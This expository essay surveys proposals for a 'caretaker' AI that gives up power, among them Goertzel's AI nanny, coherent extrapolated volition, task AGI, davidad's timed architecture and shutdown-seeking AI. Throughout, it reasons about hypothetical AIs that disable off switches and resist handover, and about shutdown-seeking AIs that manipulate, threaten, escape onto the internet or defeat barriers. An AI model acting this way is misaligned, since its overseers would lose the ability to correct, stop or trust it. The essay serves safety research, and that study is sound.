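# Can a self-modifying AI be designed to give up control once humans have a solution?

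## What would it mean for an AI to give up control?

A caretaker AI is a hypothetical AI that holds wide authority for a limited period and gives it up when a stated condition is met. The idea comes from AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. The caretaker's usual purpose is to hold off dangerous AI projects while people work out how to build powerful AI safely. Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, compared it to a nanny, who looks after children until they can manage without her.

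Suppose several governments switch on an AI that monitors the world's large computing centres and can block any project likely to produce a dangerous AI. They order it to do this until humans know how to build a safe AI, and then to hand its powers back. Thirty years later, a team of researchers announces that it has a solution, a worked-out way to make advanced AI safe.

Once researchers announce that they have a solution, somebody has to decide whether they are right, and the most capable judge available may be the caretaker AI itself. The caretaker then has to give up its powers, or somebody has to take them away. Taking them away would be hard, because the caretaker needs enough power to stop every rival AI project on Earth, and an AI that powerful could probably also stop people from switching it off.

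### Why anyone would want a caretaker

The case for a caretaker AI depends on humans being short of time to solve alignment, the problem of reliably building an advanced AI that has the goals its makers intended. Nobody can do this yet. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, says that researchers have an extremely limited understanding of how leading AI systems work and what goals they develop in training.

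The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2017), a nonprofit in Berkeley, argued that before humanity settles its long-run future, it needs a stable period in which to gain knowledge and judgement and to solve alignment in full. That period can't begin until somebody ends what MIRI called the acute risk period, the years in which artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of the thinking people do) might cause a catastrophe at any time. MIRI expected irreversible decisions made under that pressure to go catastrophically wrong. It also expected the means of ending the acute risk period to come from an AI with only the capabilities needed for that task, because each added capability makes alignment harder.

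MIRI's machine would carry out a small set of engineering tasks. The caretaker in the example has much more control to give back, because its job has no natural end and requires standing authority.

Goertzel argued that the AI should have standing authority because nobody can halt technology in practice, destructive power keeps getting easier to obtain, and human institutions are losing the ability to keep watch. He added that a permanent brake on new technology would be undesirable, so the AI must eventually give up control. His plan depends mostly on a further premise, that a caretaker is significantly easier to build than a vastly superhuman AI that people could trust outright. If that is false, the plan is circular, because people would need the solution in order to build the caretaker that is supposed to be in charge until they find it. Goertzel believes the premise because the caretaker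 would be only somewhat cleverer than people and would have strong inhibitions against changing its own goals or rapidly raising its own intelligence. He offers this engineering judgement as common sense rather than as a result.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) raises a similar worry about a related plan, in which early AI systems do the alignment research. Those systems would already have to be aligned, or people would have to get useful work out of misaligned ones. The paper instead proposes gaining time through a treaty under which states would halt development and locate the specialised chips that AI needs. In 2026, industry leaders also proposed slowing down when safety testing falls behind, but *Against Coercion* (2026) points out that they have not asked for a complete freeze.

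A caretaker could keep holding off dangerous projects after its backers had changed their minds, whereas a treaty lasts only as long as the states behind it uphold it. This makes the caretaker a firmer barrier, but it also means that someone has to design in advance how it will give up control.

### Three exits

Giving up control here means giving up the power to decide outcomes. A caretaker could do that in three ways.

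The AI could shut down. This is the cleanest way for a program on a single computer to give up control, but if the caretaker shut down, it would no longer block whatever it had been blocking.

The AI could return final decisions to a government, an international body or some other group of humans, though it might keep running as an adviser or a tool. It is unclear how much power this would actually transfer. If officials have followed the AI's advice for thirty years and continue to follow it, they have only formal power.

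An AI could also give up control to a successor, meaning any system that it builds, trains or turns itself into. Goertzel's nanny AI, for example, would have a mandate to cede control of the world to a more intelligent AI. Humans would regain control only if the successor answered to them. The first AI would also face the same control problem with its successor that its makers faced with it. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the argument that if control problems exist for humans who switch on an AI, "then they exist for AIs activating AI as well."

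A real plan could combine these. The caretaker might return decisions to people, stay on for a few years to answer questions, and then shut down.

### The four parts of a handover

Whichever exit the designers choose, they have to decide what condition must be met before the AI gives up control, who judges whether it has been met, how the AI gives up control, and what state the world should be in afterwards.

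The release condition is the event, date or judgement that ends the caretaker's authority. A date is easy to check but does not depend on whether the solution exists. Goertzel gave his AI nanny a term of 200 years, a number he called somewhat arbitrary, and the solution might be found after twenty years or still be missing at the end. "Until humans know how to build a safe AI" names the right event, but it does not specify which humans have to know, how safe the AI must be, or whether a convincing design is enough before anyone has built and tested it.

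Somebody has to judge whether humans have a solution. It could be the caretaker, a panel of scientists, a vote of governments, or one person with a veto. Human judges would be at a disadvantage, because much of what they know about the world, and perhaps about the solution, will have come from the caretaker itself. They also have to act on their verdict. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, makes both points about any plan that relies on people to call for a shutdown: they may have trouble assessing the AI, and they may be tempted to go on enjoying its benefits. That temptation would be considerable after thirty years without trouble.

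The release mechanism is the physical, legal or software means of ending the caretaker's authority, together with the people who can operate it. Examples include a power switch and a set of access keys that a court can cancel. Even when such a mechanism exists, using it may do too much harm. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that people could not simply unplug a dangerous AI because, once an AI runs inside power grids, communication networks and the financial system, shutting it down may disrupt a whole civilisation. A caretaker with worldwide reach would very likely be in that position.

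The last part of giving up control concerns what the AI leaves behind. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, give the example of an AI that is ordered to shut down while constructing a building. Dropping control of the heavy machinery at once may endanger people nearby, but if the AI first takes down what it has built, parts of it have to stay active for hours or days after the order. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, add the case of an AI that has passed its work on to other agents, so that switching off the original changes little. They argue that a proper shutdown ends the AI's influence on the world and responsibly returns control to the user.

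The solution tells people how to build a safe AI, but it does not prevent a careless or hostile group from building an unsafe one once the caretaker gives up control. A workable release condition may therefore also have to require that something else, such as a treaty, an inspectorate or a safe successor, has already taken over the job of preventing this.

### Why almost any goal favours staying switched on

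None of this would be especially hard if the caretaker had no stake in whether it kept control. The usual explanation of why it might have one starts with the utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number. For each action it could take, an agent with a utility function averages the numbers of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. It then picks the action with the highest average.

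In *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, a 2016 Scientific American article, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a robot whose only directive is to fetch coffee. The robot can't fetch coffee if someone switches it off, so it has a strong incentive to disable its own off switch, or even to get rid of anyone who might interfere. The incentive comes from the task and enough intelligence to see the connection, without anyone programming in a survival instinct. *The Off-Switch Game*, a formal study of a robot that can disable its switch, finds the same incentive in agents that take their objective for granted.

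Russell's book *Human Compatible* says that machines will act to preserve themselves given "more or less" any definite objective, and Conitzer stresses the words "more or less". An AI whose main goal is to be shut down is the clear exception. The caretaker is far from being one, because its task of guarding the world against dangerous AI never ends, unlike a task such as fetching coffee.

Suppose the caretaker's utility function gives it one point for each year of the coming century in which no dangerous AI gets loose. Suppose also that it expects 99 points if it stays in charge and 90 if it hands over to people, who are slower and less careful. It would then stay in charge because that gives it the higher expected score, even if it had no malice or love of power.

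The designers might then add a bonus, which the caretaker collects when people declare the solution ready and it steps down. With a bonus of 5, leaving is worth 95 and the caretaker still prefers to stay. With a bonus of 20, leaving is worth 110, and the caretaker has a reason to bring about the declaration whether or not the solution works. Soares and colleagues proved the corresponding result for a simple model of a shutdown button. If shutting down is worth too little to the agent, it has a reason to prevent the press, and if it is worth too much, the agent has a reason to cause one. Designs known as utility indifference would set the bonus at exactly 9, so that leaving is worth the same as staying, but they have other problems.

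The same reasoning applies to the agent's goals. An agent can expect its current goal to fare worse if its future self pursues a different one, so it has a reason to keep its goals as they are. Soares and colleagues point out that this holds even when the agent understands that its programmers meant to give it different goals. It also applies to self-modification, in which an AI changes its own code, goals or weights (the numbers, learned in training, that determine how a modern AI system behaves) or trains a replacement. A caretaker that served for decades might do this many times. If its utility function rewards leaving on time, it has a reason to build the same reward into each new version. If the designers instead added the rule about leaving as an outside restraint on a system whose goal favours staying, each rewrite could remove that rule.

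### Obeying a stop order and leaving unasked

Researchers call an AI corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down without resisting or manipulating them. Soares and colleagues list four minimum requirements. The AI must tolerate, and preferably assist, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not try to deceive or manipulate its programmers. It must tend to repair broken safety measures, such as shutdown buttons, or at least report the damage. And it must preserve its programmers' ability to correct it as it modifies itself, and any new systems it creates must be corrigible too.

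All of this describes an AI that responds well when somebody steps in. The caretaker also has orders to leave when humans have the solution, and there may be nobody there to shut it down at that point. Carey and Everitt give the two abilities separate names. An AI has *shutdown instructability* if it shuts down whenever the human asks, it makes sure that the human is in a position to ask whenever stopping would be better than going on, and people can always stop it without suffering harm. An AI has *shutdown alignment* if it shuts down whenever going on would be worse than stopping, with or without the order.

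The requirement that stopping the AI does no harm is needed because an AI could otherwise obey every order and still stay in control forever by making itself indispensable. No sensible person would then order it to stop. This requirement is hard for a caretaker AI to meet, because people install it to do something they cannot safely do without.

Shutdown alignment has a different weakness, which is that an AI can satisfy it by stopping at the right moment on its own judgement, without putting anyone else in charge. Carey and Everitt give the example of a chatbot that manipulates its user and then does the reverse of whatever the user tells it. The reversal happens to reveal what the user really values, so the chatbot does stop when it should. But it would completely fail a user whose only wish was to be obeyed.

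Each ability covers a case that the other misses. Obedience lets people end the caretaker's term even if it has misjudged the solution, but they may end it too early, perhaps under pressure from a group whose project it is blocking. Leaving unasked works even when the officials have grown comfortable and would never give the order, but it depends on the caretaker judging honestly whether the release condition has been met, despite any reason its goal gives it to stay. If it reports a flaw in the researchers' design, it may have found a real one or may be looking for a pretext to stay, and people cannot tell which unless they can check the flaw themselves.

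## Which AIs have been proposed that end their own rule, and how?

Nobody has built a caretaker AI, but a few researchers have described systems that would hold great power temporarily. Depending on the design, the AI's authority would end on a set date, when it predicts that people want it gone, when it finishes a job, or when people decline to renew its term.

### A nanny with a 200-year term

Goertzel's AI nanny would openly rule the world for a fixed period. It would exceed people in intelligence by roughly as much as people exceed apes, watch the planet through surveillance systems, and control a huge force of robots. Goertzel gives it an explicit set of goals, and it would choose the actions that it calculates will best achieve them. The set includes:

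- a strong inhibition against changing its preprogrammed goals;
- a strong inhibition against rapidly changing its general intelligence;
- a mandate to hand the world over, before 200 years are up, to an AI more intelligent than itself;
- a mandate to help abolish disease, involuntary death and shortages of basic resources;
- a mandate to prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to carry out its other goals;
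- a strong inhibition against actions whose results a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew in advance;
- a mandate to stay open-minded when thoughtful people suggest that it is misreading its goals.

Goertzel expects people to have a much better idea of what is possible after two centuries of protected research. But the mandate only requires the successor to be more intelligent. Nothing in the list requires it to be safe or accountable to people, or assigns anyone to approve it.

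Goertzel calls the list a simplified sketch, and some of its goals would conflict at the handover. If most people had grown fond of the nanny by year 200, or feared its replacement, the nanny would have a mandate to leave but also a strong inhibition against doing so. Goertzel does not say which would take priority. The ban on threatening technologies causes a similar problem. Somebody has to develop a more intelligent AI before the nanny can leave, but the nanny would have grounds to prevent this, because such an AI could stop it from doing its work.

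In his replies to critics, Goertzel treats "within 200 years" as a fixed term, although the phrase would allow an earlier handover. If researchers worked out how to build a friendly superhuman AI after only 20 years, he accepts that everyone would have to wait the remaining 180. He considers this a minor drawback, since the nanny would be keeping people alive and comfortable in the meantime. If the hard problems were still unsolved after 200 years, he suggests launching the nanny again for another couple of centuries, perhaps with a more sophisticated condition for ceding control that people or the nanny had devised by then.

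Goertzel's suggestion to relaunch the AI Nanny makes sense only if the nanny first returns its powers to people, so that they are free to decide against a relaunch. His list of goals leaves that step out. At the end of its term, the nanny would still control the robots and would be required to hand everything to a more intelligent AI, even though nobody knew how to make a safe one.

Another critic asks what would happen if somebody spotted a fatal flaw soon after the launch, when it was too late to undo. Goertzel's entire reply is "Oops." Elsewhere in the article, he says the nanny's goals would include staying smarter and more powerful than any human for the whole 200 years, so people could not take back control before then. They could only try to persuade the nanny that it had misread its goals, and Goertzel admits that it might also misread the instruction to listen. He does recommend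 getting a feel for the system before giving it too much power.

Goertzel is less worried that the AI nanny would keep control when it should give it up. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had argued that AI systems would seek resources and power much as people do. Goertzel answers that this argument is mainly evolutionary and applies to AIs competing with rivals of similar strength, which the nanny would not have. But Russell's coffee-fetching robot has no rivals either, and it still has a reason to disable its off switch. Even without rivals, whether the nanny gave up control would depend on how its mandate to do so was weighted against its other goals, and Goertzel doesn't specify the weights.

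Critics also doubted that the nanny would be easier to build than the AI it was supposed to make time for. According to an entry on the proposal on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical research on AI safety, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued that programming a safe nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of programming a fully friendly AI. If they are right, Goertzel's plan is circular, because people would have to solve most of those problems before they could build the nanny meant to give them time to solve them.

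Goertzel's article also addresses the stronger claim that the nanny would be *harder* to build than an AI that improves itself without limit and stays friendly. He finds this wholly implausible, because keeping goals fixed through radical self-modification raises deep problems that a nanny avoids by hardly modifying itself, and because nobody can be sure what a vastly superior mind will do. This is a good reason to think the nanny would be easier to build in one respect. It does not answer Muehlhauser and Salamon, because a mind somewhat above the human level, in charge of the world's robots, also needs the right goals, and a mistake in them would be just as hard to reverse.

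Goertzel also concedes that the difficulty depends on the kind of AI. He expected advanced AI to have goals that programmers write explicitly, and he thought a nanny might be a more serious problem if its designers poorly understood its inner workings. Today's leading systems fall into his harder category, because researchers barely understand their goals.

### A first program that finds its own replacement

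Seven years before Goertzel's article, Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) described a superintelligence whose first job would be to find out what humanity wants to replace it with.

Yudkowsky distinguishes what people choose from what they want. Fred asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his *volition*. The AI would predict what all of humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be, and had grown up further together. It would act where these predicted wishes strongly agree, and would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring about something specific. Where the predictions vary widely, it would leave the options open.

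In the essay, a *dynamic* is the procedure that turns facts about people into a conclusion about what they want. The programmers write the *initial dynamic*, the version that runs first. It only has to be good enough to work out what program humanity would prefer, and then to rewrite itself accordingly or make way for something else. The replacement could be a better version of the same procedure, a different AI, a legislature or a constitution. If the AI predicts that people would not want their extrapolated wishes carried out at all, and would want nothing else in its place, it shuts down in an orderly way. Yudkowsky stressed that this is not an extra rule, because an AI that does what people would want on reflection would already shut down if they would want it to.

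The AI's power could also shrink gradually. The AI gives some weight to a person's actual decision when predicting what they would want, but may override it if the person would later be horrified by the result. Suppose that people at first vote against their own extrapolated wishes on 40 questions out of 100, and the AI overrules them on all 40. Once they are wise enough to vote against those wishes on only one question, their votes decide nearly everything, without a handover on any particular day. Yudkowsky expected direct voting to arrive this way. He considered it a philosophical advantage that humanity never turns its future over to an outside god.

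That advantage depends on accepting a prediction about people in place of their own decision. The AI would calculate when people were ready to vote, and they would have little way to check the calculation. Yudkowsky thought the AI would hurt people by arguing with them or even showing its reasoning, because they ought to work out their own philosophies. The AI would therefore give no answer to someone who believed it was time to vote.

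Before the AI starts running irrevocably, Yudkowsky allows the programmers to cancel the project and to appoint a Last Judge, who looks at the predicted outcome and says yes or no. They may not adjust the result to their taste, and they have no special role once the AI is running. In Carey and Everitt's terms, the running system would have shutdown alignment if everything worked, because it would stop when stopping was right, but it would lack shutdown instructability, because nobody could simply order it to stop.

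Yudkowsky declared the essay obsolete almost at once. After two days, he noticed that he had been conflating the "initial dynamic", a first program that finds out what people want, with a nice world for them to live in afterwards. The distinction affects how easily people could get rid of the AI. Under his original rules, changes required something like a political compromise, even a change to abolish that requirement. He now wanted a sufficiently strong win to be able to rewrite the initial dynamic entirely. He left the passage in to show that he was still working on these questions, and added that he might scrap the whole idea in 2005.

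A majority strong enough to replace the AI could also use that strength against everyone else. Yudkowsky considers a case in which 80 per cent of humanity votes, through its extrapolated wishes, to disenfranchise the other 20 per cent, and he calls this a real possibility. He still declines to write a list of rights into the first program, because he expects he would get some of them wrong. He guesses that the successor would contain a bill of rights, which might bind every later system forever, even after the first AI's rule had ended.

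The computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, doubted that the process would produce a verdict. A prediction about humanity is a spread of possible futures with different probabilities, and there may be no single set of wishes that holds across all of them. He found it hard to imagine the wishes converging, however powerful the AI.

If people's wishes turned out to be too chaotic to extrapolate, Yudkowsky wanted the attempt to fail visibly and safely. The young AI would leave the question open and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way. He would let the programmers try perhaps three reasonable definitions of what humanity wants, but not force an answer.

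Hibbard's more damaging objection is that if the AI finds no common will and therefore declines to act, other people can still build a superintelligence by other methods. The AI would have withdrawn as its designers intended, but the danger that made them want it would remain. Yudkowsky's best defence is that emergency measures need much less agreement than a plan for the future. People who agree on nothing else might still agree, on reflection, that they do not want an AI to kill them. But this defence works only if the AI carries out the measures people agree on and then stays to keep them in force, with no obvious date for giving up control.

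### An AI that stops when the job is done

An AI that never takes charge of the world has much less control to give up. *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (Yudkowsky, 2016) discusses an artificial general intelligence that carries out short-term goals chosen by its users. Yudkowsky's example of a task is painting all cars pink, without going on to fill the reachable universe with pink cars. He contrasts this kind of AI with a *sovereign*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's word for an AI that makes long-term plans and acts on them by itself. The AI nanny and the superintelligence of 2004 are both sovereigns.

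The AI's authority ends when the task is complete, so the goal must be one it can complete. An Alignment Forum page on task-directed AI specifies that more effort must not keep raising the AI's score for the outcome. An AI that gets one point for every pink car has a reason to build more cars and paint those too, but it has no such reason if it gets a single point once the existing cars are pink.

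The AI may still have a reason to continue, because it can never be certain that it has finished. It could check the cars again or guard them against anyone who might repaint them, and each precaution would slightly raise its expected score. Designers would therefore also need to make the AI settle for a good enough result, which researchers call mild optimisation. The page lists mild optimisation among the unsolved subproblems.

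Users of a task AI can judge whether the cars are pink, and the AI can consult them before and during the work. But users also choose the next task, which creates what the page calls moral hazard. The builders of a sovereign are tempted to misuse their position mainly while they are building it, whereas the users of a task AI are tempted for as long as they have it.

Yudkowsky points out in *Limited AGI* that a task AI may also need fewer powers. An AI that never searches for dangerous plans is safer than one that searches everywhere and has to return a harmless answer. But such limits are difficult to maintain. More power helps with almost any task, so designers would have to guard every part of the system against the incentive to acquire it. An AI can also often derive a narrow skill that designers wanted to leave out from its more general abilities. One version of the idea is an AI that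 modifies itself very little or not at all, so that people know most of its algorithms and can expect them to stay the same. Such an AI would avoid much of the worry about whether a commitment to give up control would survive self-modification.

MIRI's 2017 plan relied on this kind of limited AI. A caretaker's job is too open-ended to count as a task in the required sense, but users could ask for something smaller. They might order the AI to build a network of sensors that finds hidden computing centres, and to stop once the network works. The people operating the network would then hold the standing authority that Goertzel gives to the nanny, and somebody would have to get them to give it up.

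Nobody has turned the idea into a working design. Yudkowsky's 2016 page lists open research problems, which MIRI and related organisations had recently become more interested in funding. According to the Alignment Forum page, aiming for a task AI instead of a sovereign might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

### A term that people can renew

In late 2022, David Dalrymple, who writes online as davidad, described a stopgap AI in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. It was meant to protect the world from catastrophe for a limited time, while people worked out the philosophy needed for a more ambitious solution.

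Most of the work would happen before anyone switched the AI on. AI tools would help people write a formal model of the world that they could read and review. Other tools would help representatives of the affected groups state, in the language of that model, which outcomes the AI must avoid. A training process would then search for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, and a checker would have to prove that the policy makes those outcomes sufficiently unlikely. If several policies passed, an algorithm would pick a fair compromise between the groups. Their representatives would compare the chosen policy with doing nothing and decide whether to deploy it, perhaps by a weighted majority vote.

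The model would contain ranges of probabilities instead of single numbers, and the proof would have to hold for the worst case within those ranges. This makes the guarantee more cautious, but it applies to the real world only if the ranges include the true probabilities. davidad thought that if one of his main assumptions was false, people would find out before deployment, and the project would fail without causing a catastrophe.

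A timer ends the AI's authority. Suppose the term is 30 years and the AI earns a score *r* for each year. In training, it learns to maximise *r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*₃₀. Nothing that happens from year 31 onwards affects this total, so the AI gains nothing from an extra year in power. In his comments on the plan, davidad concludes that such a system has no reason to persuade people to extend the term or to get round the timer in any other way. The exception is a system that has learned to pursue something other than its score, which he relies on the formal proof to rule out.

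The same sum gives the policy no reason to leave either, because staying on in year 31 would not lower it. The policy might leave its machines running, or start something in year 29 that gets out of control in year 32. davidad recognises at least part of this problem, because he hopes the policy will also care "quite a lot" about shutting itself down gracefully on time. The designers would have to reward the shutdown within the 30 years, for instance by scoring how much the AI has wound down before the end.

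He gives two very different lengths for the term. In the original draft, the founding coalition might choose some number of decades. In the comments, he describes top-level agents that run for only days, after which human operators deliberate about whether to deploy one again. The shorter term gives people far more opportunities to stop, but it also requires far more decisions. With a three-day term, the operators would have to decide more than 3,600 times in 30 years, and they would probably be approving redeployment out of habit long before the end.

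Still, a term that expires has an advantage over an off switch. The AI stops unless people act, so nobody has to confront a powerful AI and order it to stop. It is less clear whether people could manage without it. davidad expected the AI to spend an initial period building planetary-scale infrastructure, which people would then have to take over or do without.

He gave the plan about a 30 per cent chance of working in time, and called it a research agenda rather than something humanity already knows how to build. In March 2024 he added a note saying the draft was largely out of date. Its replacement was Safeguarded AI, the thesis for a research programme he directed at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. He had stopped using Open Agency Architecture as the name of a particular plan, but he still considered the new programme an example of an open agency architecture.

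### A date or an event

In the abstract of his journal version, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), Goertzel describes a nanny that would delay the Singularity (the arrival of dramatically superhuman AI) until humanity more fully understands how to bring it about in a positive way, rather than until a fixed date. He also gives the option of delaying it forever, but a nanny that did so would not be a caretaker.

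A fixed end date may come before the solution or long after it. Nobody knows how long the research will take, so no date reliably avoids both mistakes. davidad describes the same trade-off when he discusses a term of decades. A long term prolongs the harm from arrangements that people cannot change until it ends, and a short one may expire before they have solved alignment.

An event avoids both mistakes if people can recognise it when it happens, but the AI may be able to influence its timing. The AI cannot change when the year 2200 arrives, but it could hurry or delay a declaration that the solution is ready by helping or obstructing the researchers, or by influencing the people who judge the result. Goertzel's nanny would be very well placed to do this, since it would already be deciding which technologies people may develop. An event is therefore the better release condition only if the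 AI has no stake in the judgment or people can make that judgment without the AI affecting it.

Designers could use both methods, so that the AI's authority lapsed every ten years unless people renewed it, and ended early if they agreed that they had a solution. If the people in charge were deadlocked, the AI would stop. That default makes sense if the main danger is an AI that never gives up control, but not if a rival group is a few months away from building something worse.

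| Proposal | Release condition | Judge | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI nanny | 200 years have passed; in the 2012 version, humanity understands how to proceed well | A clock, for the 200-year term | Control passes to a more intelligent AI |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | People would want something else on reflection, or their votes come to match their considered wishes | The AI, by predicting what people would want | The AI rewrites or replaces itself, shuts down, or gives way to direct voting |
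| Task-based AGI | The task is complete | The users | The AI stops, and the users choose what to do next |
| Open Agency Architecture | The term runs out, after days or decades | A clock, with people deciding on any renewal | The AI shuts down unless people deploy it again |

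## Can an AI be given the goal of being shut down?

An AI whose main goal was its own shutdown would have no motive to stop people from switching it off. Several researchers have proposed building one. They would put obstacles between the AI and its off switch, and remove them once the AI had done some useful work, so the AI would work in order to be switched off. If it ever became powerful enough to get past the obstacles, it would use that power to shut itself down.

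### How the sign of a reward changes what an agent does

The idea has a mathematical basis in reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which an AI receives a numerical reward at each step and learns to choose the actions that bring the highest total. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) worked out what an ideal agent of this kind would do if some of its actions ended its existence. Their agents are versions of AIXI, a mathematical model of general intelligence. No computer can run AIXI, but researchers use it to reason about how very capable agents would behave.

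AIXI predicts what it will observe next, and its probabilities can add up to less than 1. If only two observations are possible and it gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, then 0.1 is missing. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing 0.1 as the probability that the agent has died and will observe nothing more. They proved that such an agent makes the same choices as one that expects death to be a permanent state in which every reward is zero.

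Zero is a poor result for an agent if its other rewards are positive, and a good one if they are negative. Suppose an agent has three steps left and can switch itself off before the first. The second row below shows the same rewards with 1 subtracted from each.

| Rewards | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total if it carries on | Total if it stops at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0 |
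| Negative | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.8 | −1.5 | 0 |

The agent with positive rewards carries on, while the agent with negative rewards stops at once. An agent that has stopped receives no further rewards, so subtracting the same amount from every reward leaves the value of stopping at zero and makes every other course of action worse. Normally, this subtraction wouldn't change what the agent does, because every course of action would lose the same total and the best one would remain the best.

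Martin and colleagues studied an agent that already knows how its environment works. They proved that if its rewards are never negative, it avoids any action that would certainly kill it at once, and if they are always negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. The result depends on death having a value of zero by default. If designers instead treat shutdown as an ordinary state and choose a reward for it, the agent compares that reward with what it expects from its other options.

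An agent that has to learn about its environment can never observe its own death, so every time it survives a risk, it becomes more confident that there was no risk. Martin and colleagues showed that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying on its present course eventually falls to zero, whatever the true chance is. AIXI may still believe that some action it has never tried would kill it. This suggests that a shutdown-seeking agent that kept surviving would become less confident in the methods it had been using and look for others.

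Martin and colleagues suggested that negative rewards could serve as a tripwire, a mechanism that stops an AI when it becomes dangerously capable. A sufficiently intelligent AI might get round a tripwire imposed by people, but an agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it was competent enough, instead of improving itself further. Nobody would have to specify the danger level in advance. They called the proposal tentative and warned that such an agent would itself be a safety risk. Giving it a reasonably safe way to destroy itself would be a considerable design problem.

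### Shutdown as payment for work

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) develops the idea into a way of getting work out of an AI. The AI's only final goal would be shutdown, but its designers would make it do something useful first. For example, if they worried that the AI would learn to hack, they could lock its off switch in a safe with a cryptographic code and offer to open the safe in return for work. The AI would do the work unless it learned to hack, in which case it would open the safe and switch itself off.

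Shutdown has the advantage of being much easier to define than a goal such as human flourishing. It could mean that the AI's use of computing power falls below a set level. Designers could train the AI in an environment with a shutdown button and give it a large reward for pressing it. The same goal would suit an AI that manages a business and one that writes code.

The training could still go wrong. Goldstein and Robinson point out that the AI might come to care about pressing the button instead of shutting down. It would then have a reason to disconnect the button and keep pressing it. It might also learn to shut down as many times as possible. Conitzer suggests making the goal "to press the button and thereby shut itself down". Pressing a disconnected button wouldn't achieve that goal, but the designers would still have to train the AI to pursue exactly that goal.

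Shutdown also ends the AI's precautions, because an AI that has shut down can't keep checking that it has, the way a task-based AI might keep checking its pink cars.

But an AI that feared it would get only one attempt at shutting down might first try to disempower people so that they could not interfere. Goldstein and Robinson reply that people might stop it from disempowering them, so the AI would do better just to try to shut down. People who noticed what it was doing could also let it shut down at once. This is a good answer if the AI's owners don't mind losing it, but the governments that rely on a caretaker would mind a great deal.

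*Self-shutdown AI*, which received an honourable mention in the AI Alignment Awards contest, applies the design to a case where researchers want a program that finds a chain of amino acids that matches a given three-dimensional protein shape. They put an AI on an isolated computer and tell it to get itself shut down as soon as possible. A checking program will shut it down if it submits a good enough solution. Sending a single message to a certain internet address will also shut it down, and anyone on a list of people will shut it down if the AI manages to contact them.

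If the AI escapes onto the internet, it sends the message and stops. The researchers then find the security hole, fix it and start again. An AI whose goal was to solve the protein problem might instead have taken over the world's computers to work on it.

The proposal also gives examples of how this could fail. The AI might build a second AI to tell it how to shut down, and the second AI might cause a disaster. The original AI might start by gathering resources, because resources help with almost any goal. Or it might ignore its instructions. The design protects people only if the AI takes the quickest route to shutdown.

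### Misbehaving in order to be switched off

People switch off machines that misbehave, so an AI with the goal of being switched off has a reason to misbehave. Soares and colleagues preferred utility indifference because they expected agents with this goal to manipulate people into pressing the shutdown button.

Goldstein and Robinson see two risks in giving an AI the goal of being shut down. It might do harm, or people might have to switch it off so often that it was useless. They treat both as faults in the environment the designers built, and argue that the designers can correct them because the AI ends up switched off. In their example, an AI meant to produce cute pictures of animals produces disturbing ones so that people will turn it off. The designers could respond by giving the next version a "slow shutdown" whenever it misbehaved, cutting its computing power until it was almost off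 and could do nothing to speed up the process. Producing cute pictures would then be the better way to reach its goal.

Goldstein and Robinson say the objection would be decisive only if someone showed that no environment could make honest work the AI's best route to shutdown. They are open to this being true of superintelligent AI, but doubt that anyone could easily prove it.

Their answer works for disturbing pictures because the first failure does little damage. If people were reluctant to switch the AI off, it would have a reason to do something they could not ignore. It would also be unusually well placed to make threats, because being switched off in response would achieve its goal. An AI that wanted money, by contrast, would risk losing its chance to get it if it threatened to wreck a power station. People could avoid the damage by shutting the shutdown-seeking AI down at the first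 credible threat, but then threatening them would be easier than working, and the AI would be of little use.

Goldstein and Robinson also suggest using shutdown-seeking AIs only during development. Designers would use them to test whether a training process was safe, then use the same process to build AIs with other goals. This avoids what they call a safety tax, the usefulness people give up for safety. A high tax would tempt some firms to build more dangerous AIs instead. But the AIs that firms released would lack the tripwire.

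### Four assumptions behind a proof

Conitzer describes two ways of combining shutdown with useful work. The AI could have shutdown as its main goal and the work as a secondary goal that it pursues if it fails to shut down. Or shutdown could be its only goal, and people would promise to switch it off if it did the work reasonably well. In both cases he proposes a weak inner barrier and a strong outer one, with an off switch between them. An AI with any ability that would worry people should be able to get through the inner barrier and reach the switch.

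He then asks under what assumptions one could prove that this works. He represents an AI by a list of scores, one for each ability. Suppose that only hacking and persuasion matter, and that an AI with scores of 10 and 6 would be dangerous. The proof needs a lower pair of scores, say 7 and 4, for which four things are true:

- Any AI with at least these scores can get through the inner barrier.
- People will at some point try an AI with scores in between, say 8 and 5, and will finish evaluating it before they try a more powerful one.
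- That AI will immediately go through the barrier and press the switch.
- People will then immediately stop creating stronger AIs.

If the same is true for every dangerous combination of scores, people will never create a dangerous AI. Conitzer proves this by contradiction. If people had created the AI with scores of 10 and 6, they must already have tried the one with 8 and 5, which would have gotten through the barrier and pressed the switch. People would then have stopped, so they could not have created the more powerful AI.

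Conitzer calls these assumptions "rather strong" and says they are meant to show how hard it is to make the design foolproof. The designers have to anticipate every dangerous ability. If they overlook one, an AI could acquire it without being able to reach the switch. Abilities also have to grow gradually, because an AI that went straight from 6 to 11 in hacking would give no warning.

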